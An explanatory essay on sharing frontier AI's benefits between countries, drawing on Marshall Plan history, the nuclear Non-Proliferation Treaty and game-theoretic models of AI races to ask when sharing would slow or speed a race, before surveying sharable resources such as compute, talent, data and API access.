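# Sharing the benefits of frontier AI between countries: what the Marshall Plan evidence shows

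## What is AI benefit sharing, and why compare it with the Marshall Plan?

AI benefit sharing is the effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of artificial intelligence. The idea has gained support because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and markets may spread the gains to other countries slowly or unevenly. Some advocates treat benefit sharing as development policy. Others hope that countries with a share in the gains will have less reason to race for the technology and more reason to cooperate on its dangers. One historical model for exchanging benefits for cooperation is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1951.

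Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. A race incentive is what a country expects to gain by developing AI faster, or less safely, than it otherwise would. That gain includes both the rewards for coming first and the harm the country avoids by not coming second.

The definition of benefit sharing above follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* uses a narrower definition, which requires fair access "under conditions of safety" and includes keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Giving away a useful but dangerous model could therefore count as benefit sharing under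 the broad definition but not the narrow one. A transfer that changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, as a large shipment of advanced chips might, is better called power sharing.

### Who leads, and who is excluded

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China comes second, far behind in hardware but only months behind in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that anyone can download and run trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. In October the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months, and the best downloadable model at hacking was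 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

An excluded country here means one without control over frontier AI. Many excluded countries have plenty of access. Dennis and colleagues noted that by January 2025, people in most of the world could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But these countries have no say over whether that access continues, and this is true of American allies too. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, July 2026) described the American administration as blocking allied countries from the most powerful models.

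Excluded countries differ in what they could do about their position, and it helps to separate rivals, capable middle powers and importing countries.

A rival can compete for the frontier. China is the clear case, although it trails the frontier more than it is shut out of it, and Dennis and colleagues count it among the frontier states. A rival could do the most damage to cooperation, by skimping on safety to catch up or by getting around the leader's restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. A rival's cooperation could also help the most, since a pact to slow down would achieve little unless the rival signed it. A rival can also offer benefits of its own. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's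 top diplomat was calling for a global AI cooperation organisation in the same week that the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models.

A capable middle power could build strong AI or block an agreement, but does not lead. In the Netherlands, for example, ASML makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and the United States has had to coordinate its chip export restrictions with the Dutch, as well as with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such countries can make an export control or a safety agreement work, or quietly let others evade it. Other middle powers have softer leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines middle powers by their influence over how companies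 deploy their models, which can come from a large market or active regulators. Middle powers can also fund a national AI programme, and Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) warned them to prepare for a choice between doing so and taking ready-made American technology with conditions attached.

Importing countries, which include Malawi and most other low-income countries, will use AI that others build and cannot realistically race to build it themselves. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that their real opportunity is in adopting AI. Importing countries have less leverage over a race, but they can back or oppose one side's rules in international forums, and they can apply common safety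 standards or become places where developers escape them. A country may also affect the race more through its ports than through its laboratories. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

### Three motives for sharing

Dennis and colleagues group the arguments for benefit sharing under three motives. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from people using the term "benefit sharing" with different motives in mind.

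The first is growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity or improve health care and schooling where they live. But people need devices, electricity and a reliable connection to use it, so rich countries may gain sooner and more. Automation could also erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument at a summit in India in February 2026. UN News (2026) quoted his fear that many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age and reported his target of $3 billion to help prevent this. The American delegation at the same summit also said that developing countries were falling behind. In The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the delegation offered an export programme for American AI as the remedy and firmly rejected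 global governance.

Technological self-determination is a different aim. Dennis and colleagues define it as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A country could grow richer by using foreign AI and still lack this capacity. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7's think-tank network, describes access as "fragile and reversible", because a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw it. A promise to share AI may even leave a country more exposed than it would have been without one, if its government plans hospitals or tax offices around the promised service and the provider then reneges.

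Sharing also has geopolitical aims, which are mostly the giver's. A frontier state might share in order to win diplomatic support and market share from its competitors. It might make access conditional on safety standards, a bargain that Dennis and colleagues compare with Atoms for Peace, the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. It might share defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws, because attacks cross borders. Or it might share to reduce the pressure to race, since a country that can count on a decent share of the proceeds has less need to gamble on coming first. But Dennis and colleagues also warn that some kinds of sharing bring a trailing country close enough to the front that racing starts to look worthwhile.

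These motives conflict. A contract that requires a recipient to use only the provider's cloud, or forbids it to develop competing models, may suit the provider's strategy and spread useful services quickly, but it defeats self-determination. A recipient that sees this will value the offer less, so the offer will do little to change its incentive to race.

Some people favour sharing the benefits of AI even when doing so serves no strategic purpose. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights and the worldwide stock of knowledge that every invention draws on. On their view, Malawi has a claim even though it threatens nobody. A programme meant only to slow an AI race would have little reason to spend much there, and would direct most of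 its effort to countries able to join the race.

### The Marshall Plan in outline

In 1947 Western Europe was short of fuel and food. De Long and Eichengreen put its industrial production that year at 70% of the prewar norm in *The Marshall Plan* (1991). A harsh winter had forced governments to divert coal from factories to home heating, and in February shortages closed perhaps a fifth of the British industry that ran on coal and electricity. The region had four-fifths of its 1938 food supply and twenty million more people to feed.

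Europe was short of goods that only the United States could supply in quantity, and it could not earn the dollars to buy them. Contemporaries called this the dollar gap. Europe's total gold and dollar deficit came to more than $8 billion in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). Communist parties were already large in France and Italy, and American officials feared that economic collapse would bring them to power.

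Secretary of State George Marshall proposed aid to Europe in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947. He gave no figure or detailed scheme, and asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme themselves. Sixteen countries met in Paris in July and by September had asked for $19 billion. The invitation had not excluded the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused it, objecting that countries would have to reveal their national economic plans, and pressed its satellites to refuse as well. Congress passed the Economic Cooperation Act, which became law on 3 April 1948.

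From 1948 to 1951 the United States contributed $13.2 billion, by De Long and Eichengreen's count. Britain received $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion and West Germany $1.4 billion, together two-thirds of the total. Other estimates range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the plan's end date and which related programmes they include. More than 90% of the aid came as grants.

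Little Marshall Plan aid arrived as cash that governments could spend freely. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl describes the procedure in his 2008 overview, *The Marshall Plan, 1948–1951*. A country asked for particular goods, and an American agency judged the request against a list of priorities and paid the dollars. The recipient country paid for the goods in its own currency, into an account called a counterpart fund, and needed American approval to spend that money. A shipment of machinery could therefore equip a factory and also provide francs or lire for a power station or a railway.

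Half the money went on food in the first year. Over the whole period, 60% went on food, feed, fertiliser, industrial materials and semi-finished goods, a sixth on fuel and another sixth on machinery, vehicles and other commodities. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Examples of Marshall Plan Aid* lists individual purchases, including new machine tools for Ford's British factories and propellers for French aircraft makers.

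The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) approved all this. Congress set it up outside the State Department, partly because the Republican majority distrusted a department under Democratic control. Its head was Paul Hoffman, a Republican and the president of the carmaker Studebaker. The ECA had a 600-man office in Paris and a mission in each recipient country. The recipients had their own joint body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). It reviewed national programmes, pressed its members to remove trade barriers, and recommended how to divide the aid among them, which caused much bickering.

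The United States had already sent Europe aid on a similar scale before the Marshall Plan, about $11 billion between July 1945 and December 1947. That money went mainly on relief, through uncoordinated programmes that Washington could stop at any time. The Marshall Plan replaced these with a commitment over several years (though Congress still voted the funds annually), a single administrator and a list of policies that the recipients promised to follow. Ritschl reports broad agreement among researchers that whatever effect the plan had came far more from those political conditions than from the amount of money.

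### What the comparison can and cannot test

Politicians have called for new Marshall Plans for the Middle East, refugees, cities, and countries hit by Ebola. The Congressional Research Service observes that such calls usually invoke the plan's success or scale without discussing its details. OODA Loop's *An AI Marshall Plan* describes chief executives and officials who think AI deserves a modern version of the plan. The proposals include an American-led alliance.

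When people called for a Marshall Plan for Eastern Europe in 1991, De Long and Eichengreen pointed out that the argument holds only if the original plan did what people credit it with and its lessons apply to the new case. Both conditions need checking for AI, and checking them one mechanism at a time is more useful than asking whether the whole plan "worked".

The Marshall Plan record is good evidence of how outside help changes governments and firms. Historians can examine whether a finance minister changed a budget because aid depended on it, whether a joint body got its members to keep their promises to one another, and whether managers who had toured American factories ran their own differently afterwards. The AI counterparts are conditions on model access, shared institutions and training. The institutions and incentives involved have changed less since 1950 than the technology has.

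The comparison is weaker in other respects. France and Britain already had engineers, banks and factories, and needed materials to restart production. Many countries that import AI lack much of that base, so the same help could achieve less. The recipients in 1948 also had few other sources of dollars, whereas a government today can weigh an American offer against a Chinese one.

Marshall Plan goods were also safer to give than AI, because nobody could turn a shipload of wheat against the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an AI model anyone can download, had turned newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

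The largest gap in the Marshall Plan evidence concerns technology races. No recipient was competing with the United States to develop a dangerous technology during the programme, so the plan cannot show whether generosity would have persuaded a competitor to stop. The Soviet Union, the state that most resembled a rival in 1947, turned the offer down. The evidence applies most directly to countries like the Netherlands, less to countries like Malawi, and hardly at all to China. The theory of races is a better starting point for understanding how a rival might respond to a share of the benefits.

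## When would sharing benefits slow an AI race, and when would it speed one up?

Sharing benefits slows an AI race when it makes the trailing country better off staying out than racing. It can speed the race up when the shared technology also improves that country's chance of winning.

### A worked bargain

Suppose two countries, a leader and a laggard, are competing for an AI system worth 100 to whichever builds it first. Racing costs each of them 10, and the laggard wins with probability 0.2.

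If the laggard refuses the deal and races, it can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. This is its outside option, so it will stay out of the race only for a share above 10.

The leader spends 10 to build the system whether or not there is a race. Without a race, it ends up with 90. In a race it can expect only 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so it will offer up to 20 to avoid one. Any share between 10 and 20 leaves both sides better off. That range exists because the laggard saves the 10 it would have spent on racing.

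Now suppose the leader has already shared some technology, and this has raised the laggard's chance of winning to 0.35. Racing is now worth 25 to the laggard and 55 to the leader, so the share has to lie between 25 and 35. Both ends of the range have moved up by 15. An offer of 15 would have prevented a race earlier, but it is now too low.

Suppose the odds are the original ones, but a race also has a 10% chance of destroying the prize, perhaps through an accident that a leader working alone would have had time to avoid. The laggard can now expect 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 from racing, and the leader 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62. The range widens to between 8 and 28, because avoiding a race now saves 10 in expected damage as well as the laggard's 10 in costs. The leader's limit moves more than the laggard's because the leader expected to win most of what a disaster would destroy.

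| Situation | Least the laggard accepts | Most the leader offers |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard wins with probability 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Shared technology raises this to 0.35 | 25 | 35 |
| Original odds, 10% chance that a race destroys the prize | 8 | 28 |

The width of the range always equals the laggard's racing cost plus the expected damage from a race. The laggard's odds of winning affect only how the two sides divide the prize. But in the example the danger is fixed and both sides keep their word, while real racers choose how careful to be and can break promises.

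### How enmity affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The safety level is the team's chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

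A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know each other's capabilities. If Δ is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, the winner's safety level is:

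s = Δ / e when Δ is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

The formula comes from the runner-up's incentive to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must set its own slightly below s − Δ to win. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it accepted defeat. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is at or below Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With an advantage (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the winner runs a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 20%.

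Adding teams to the race raises the risk of disaster, because the best team's lead over the second-best tends to shrink. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formula gives an average disaster risk of 23% for two teams and 45% for five. The risk can also rise when teams learn more about their competitors' positions.

Enmity (e) in this model measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, whatever the reason. A country that could count on a share of the winner's gains would therefore have a lower e, even if it disliked the winner just as much. Everyone still races in the model, though, so it shows only that sharing could make a race safer.

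### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a promise of this kind in 2020, called the Windfall Clause. AI companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The proposal was meant to promote fairness, but Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model and proved that it also makes the racers safer.

To prove this, suppose the winner pledges a fraction τ of its profits, and let w measure how much companies dislike the donation, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge multiplies everyone's payoffs by 1 − τw, which doesn't change anyone's choice of safety level. It also multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), which is below 1 whenever companies pledge something and prefer the donation to a disaster. In the formula above, lower enmity means higher safety, unless the winner was already fully safe.

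If companies in the earlier case, with an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, pledge half their profits to causes they rate at w = 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Although the winner gives away half its profits, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

Bova and colleagues also found that companies have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous, which matches the wider range in the third row of the table. But a leader that is far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing by joining. In their version, the clause also takes effect only if all the competitors have joined.

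This would be harder to apply to countries. The proof assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is true of profits but much less true of military dominance. The winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to leave the clause as they learned who was ahead, but that finding covers only the period before anyone wins. O'Keefe and colleagues had already warned that a company with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state would have even less to fear from a court.

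This is a commitment problem: a promise fails to persuade because its maker will later gain by breaking it.

### Why money may fail where knowledge works

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for deals that both sides would keep without a court to enforce them. In their model, two states build up AI knowledge over many periods. Each discovery is useful in itself and might also produce "transformative AI", which ends the contest and leaves the loser worse off. Research costs money, and new technology sometimes fails in ways that hurt both states.

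If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stop racing, the laggard can start racing again once it has the money.

Regular payments also fail, for a less obvious reason. While the laggard stays out of the race, the leader keeps researching and the gap grows. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race effectively, and the leader no longer needs to pay. Foreseeing this, the laggard would rejoin the race just before that point. The leader would expect that and stop paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to leave the deal earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first, so the deal never starts.

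Sharing knowledge avoids this problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, and in return the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. Because the gap between them stays the same, the laggard can always go back to racing with the same chance of winning it had at the start, and the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. Shared technology only keeps the laggard's chance from falling in this deal, whereas in the worked bargain it raised that chance from 0.2 to 0.35.

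Both sides gain from the arrangement. The laggard receives a steady supply of useful technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because the leader has already tested everything it shares. But the laggard gives up the most valuable technology, because the leader keeps the final discovery that produces transformative AI. A rival might refuse these terms, as the Soviet Union refused Marshall aid.

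Stafford and Trager find that regular cash payments can work if discoveries come slowly, because the laggard can then expect many payments before they stop. In some cases only cash works. Sharing knowledge works better when useful advances come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, so that the agreement should last. Useful advances in AI do come quickly, but it is doubtful that transformative AI is a long way off, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect human-level AI within a decade.

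A leader could also compensate a laggard without transferring knowledge, by letting it use the technology remotely. Stafford and Trager mention this option only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because people in most countries use frontier AI this way. A country that rents a model may learn little about how to build the next one. If it becomes less able to compete, the provider has less strategic reason to keep the service running.

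### When the gap is too small or too large

Stafford and Trager find that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead, if ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A laggard with little chance of winning accepts a modest deal, or drops out without one.

The effect can disappear when ordinary advances are valuable enough to make research worthwhile for a laggard with no hope of winning. The leader may then prefer not to share with a competitor that will keep working but poses little threat. It will share only if the laggard is close enough to overtake it, but a laggard that is too close will refuse the offer and try to win instead. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

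In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing, so they can make a deal only when the gap is exactly two. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing to a quarter of its original value, no gap allowed a deal. The laggard had become easier to satisfy, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. A larger penalty for losing can therefore help cooperation. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, however, the two sides race whatever the gap.

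The result complicates the case for export controls. By widening the gap, they reduce what a laggard can demand, but they may also remove the leader's reason to keep any bargain it makes. Nobody knows whether the present gap between the United States and China is in the workable range. The model counts discoveries in equal units, which real research doesn't come in. Stafford and Trager suggest that, in practice, the leader could agree to hand over all its research up to a certain date.

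An agreement might also fail because one side cheats in secret. Stafford and Trager tested two versions of this problem. In the first, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving technology. Some deals collapse, but others survive because the laggard has too little to gain from cheating, which happens when transformative AI is far away or when failures are likely or very harmful. In the second, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at each scheduled date. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding something. Both versions assume that only one side can hide its research from the other, whereas in an AI race both rivals might be able to.

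### The nuclear bargain

The closest real test is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade.

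The superpowers began revising the treaty in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV of the final text promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not building any.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear states could soon grow enormously. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager think their model fits this case. In their account, the superpowers agreed to share civil nuclear technology because some states were close to a bomb, and most other states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted the technology and were not too close to a bomb themselves.

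Scholars disagree about whether this was a trade. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the states without weapons, whatever the United States intended. Swango's account supports them on this point, since he describes those states as insisting on something in exchange.

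A more serious objection is that civil nuclear aid helped countries build bombs. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that recipients were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. This is the danger in the second row of the table, where shared technology improves the laggard's odds. The correlation may exaggerate the effect, because governments that already wanted a bomb had an extra reason to ask for help.

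Other evidence favours the treaty. Fuhrmann found that joining it made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civil technology had persuaded some countries to join. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to sign non-proliferation agreements. A plausible reading of all these findings is that civil aid increased the ability to build weapons, while the conditions attached to it reduced the number of countries that tried. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other things also helped, including the protection some countries had from a nuclear-armed ally.

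The NPT is weaker evidence about a race between two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its first draft together, then kept adding to their own arsenals for most of the Cold War. They exchanged civil nuclear technology for restraint by other countries, many of which resembled today's capable middle powers. Both superpowers also already had the bomb, whereas nobody has yet won the AI race. AI would also be harder to inspect. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

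### When catching up makes a race safer

If shared technology does help a laggard catch up, the race does not necessarily become more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The effect of catching up depends on how hostile the two states are and how well the laggard's existing technology works.

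When hostility is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard takes the risk of deploying technology it only half understands, because waiting probably means losing. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, which lowers the shared risk.

When hostility is moderate or the technology of the country that is behind is poor, that country holds off on deploying. Catching up gives it a reason to deploy, which raises the shared risk. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to match a new American weapon, but Russia might.

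This model suggests that some catching up by China, which is capable and has tense relations with the United States, could reduce the danger. The same help could make a weaker but equally hostile state more dangerous by making it capable enough for a gamble to be worthwhile. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, for example through institutions that build trust. In their model, greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

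Sharing safety research can also make a disaster more likely, because states may use a technology more recklessly when it becomes safer, an effect known as risk compensation. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back if the most powerful version available to them carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster per use. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race. Research that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster.

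Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety knowledge with rivals anyway, because no state gains if its competitor loses control of a superintelligent system. There is a precedent in the United States telling the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues partly support this view, finding that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because hostile states may deploy their most powerful technology with or without those improvements. The case for sharing safety research is therefore stronger with a hostile rival than with a mild competitor, provided that the improvement is large.

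### Is racing rational at all?

All these models give at least one side a reason to race. Several recent papers question whether it has one.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build human-level AI receives A, and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still has a chance x of coming first. Accelerating is each side's best choice, whatever the other does, if:

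(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did. If the left side is smaller than c, each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to hold back too.

Benefit sharing can make mutual restraint stable where both countries would otherwise race. Let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.3 and c be 12. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than c, so both race. If the winner has to pass 20 to the loser, A falls to 80 and B rises to 40. The left side is now 8, which is less than c, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual racing also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint.

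They also consider a longer contest in which countries earn returns from AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if it brings good returns in the meantime. Regularly sharing benefits, and stopping when a country accelerates, could provide such returns as long as the final breakthrough is not imminent.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. By their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest would both keep to a mutual pause if they thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the loser could expect 30% of the value of a safe victory, they would keep to the pause even if they thought a catastrophe would be only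 0.8 times as bad.

A country must be far more afraid to pause while the other side races than to keep a joint pause. The threshold for pausing alone is 8.9 in the winner-takes-all case and 5.9 with the 30% share. Sharing therefore makes a joint pause much easier to keep, but does much less to justify pausing alone.

Roussel and colleagues' model also conflicts with the idea of a hopeless laggard. In their winner-takes-all case, the threshold for joining a pause rises towards 4.2 as a country falls further behind. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that the only downside of racing is added danger, so a laggard never saves money by giving up. Frontier AI is extremely expensive, so Stafford and Trager's assumption that racing costs money is more realistic.

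Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that supporters of racing overrate its rewards. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of catastrophic risks, including war and loss of control over AI. They lower racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. A competitor could steal the leading model, train its own models on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres.

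With these changes, a country does no better by racing alone than it does if both countries hold back. But the numbers are based on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's judgements of how the outcomes rank, and if a rival is certain to race, a country still does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that if one country holds back, the other is more likely to do so.

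Governments' beliefs about these payoffs matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes a winner-takes-all contest. They doubt that China sees AI this way, since its public statements and behaviour do not suggest a rush to build superintelligence. The large-scale smuggling of chips into China does not show that it is racing, because ordinary commercial competitors would want those chips too. If China is not racing, the leading country could end up sharing benefits in return for restraint that China would have shown anyway. Rendall and colleagues fear a worse outcome, in which American talk of a race persuades China to start racing.

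### Which countries the argument covers

The bargain makes sense only if the laggard would otherwise race. In the worked example, a country with less than a 10% chance of winning would spend 10 on racing for an expected gain of less than 10. It would stay out without being paid, so the leader has no reason to pay it. Most importing countries are in this position because their chance of winning is close to zero.

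Some capable middle powers might start a serious AI programme of their own, but the nuclear bargain gives reason to hope that they could be persuaded not to. The offer could include a promise of protection. Stafford and Trager note that, when giving up a technology, countries under an ally's nuclear umbrella will take risks that a major power would not.

Other middle powers could not win the race but could affect who does. Suppose the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking equipment, could raise the laggard's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.35 by selling it equipment. If winning is worth 100, the equipment is worth 15 to the laggard. The leader would then have to offer the laggard 15 more to stay out, so it would be willing to pay the Netherlands up to 15 not to sell. Both sides might bid for Dutch cooperation, which gives the Netherlands far more bargaining power than its own chance of building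 frontier AI would suggest.

An importing country has a weaker version of this power if smugglers use its ports. The cooperation of other importing countries matters for reasons outside the race models, such as their support for common safety standards and international rules. The leading country may want to share AI with Malawi for these reasons, or because people there would benefit, but it should not expect this to make China slow down.

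## Which AI benefits can be shared, and what does each one risk?

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms, which roughly follow the stages of making and selling AI: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money that AI earns. A leader's choice among them matters in a race, because chips or training methods are more likely than money or a medical app to improve a laggard's chance of winning.

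The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* instead divides the field by purpose, into redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The last purpose limits sharing, so the three-way division by form is more useful for comparing offers.

### Resources for building AI

Compute is the most flexible resource, because the same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. Several states can buy a shared facility and divide the time on it, much as European states share the particle-physics laboratory CERN, or a government, charity, development bank or cloud company can pay part of a developer's computing bill. Rich countries have built public facilities, such as the American National AI Research Resource, mostly for their own researchers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends giving such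 facilities an explicit duty to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors sharing the cost.

A giver keeps far more control over rented compute than over chips it has shipped. A cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses, could classify the work to detect the training of a high-risk model, and can close the account. It can also choose whether to rent out raw hardware, which lets skilled users design new kinds of model, or ready-made tools, which suit people who only want to build an application. To keep control after shipping chips to another country, the giver would need controls built into the chips, which Dennis and colleagues thought in 2025 still required substantial research.

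Donors can share talent by paying for university partnerships, training centres and research grants. Nobody can take the skills back, but the people who have them may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A training programme in a country with few AI jobs may end up supplying workers to companies in richer countries.

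Shared data helps most with languages and problems that commercial developers neglect. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, collected public training data in dozens of under-represented languages. A data trust would license data to AI developers in return for a percentage of their revenue, so the people who supplied the data would earn something. Open datasets may be too small to train an advanced model on their own, and they do little to help a country that wants to compete in building frontier AI.

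Training methods cost almost nothing to copy and may be the most dangerous resource to give a rival. Companies rarely publish enough of their code, model designs and procedures for others to repeat their work, because their business depends on keeping these secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, and licence terms that vary by country. Both have widened access to medicines. But a patent pool covers only methods that companies have disclosed, not their trade secrets.

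These resources are worth little separately. *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024) discusses the example of sending chips to Uruguay, where nobody could be sure that engineers would be available to use them. This is a problem for anyone hoping to slow a race. China already has the engineers and the data, so extra chips would relieve its main shortage. The same chips would do much less for Malawi, which is also short of the resources needed to use them.

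### Access to finished systems

People can use a finished AI system through an application such as ChatGPT, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Either way, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can record requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts.

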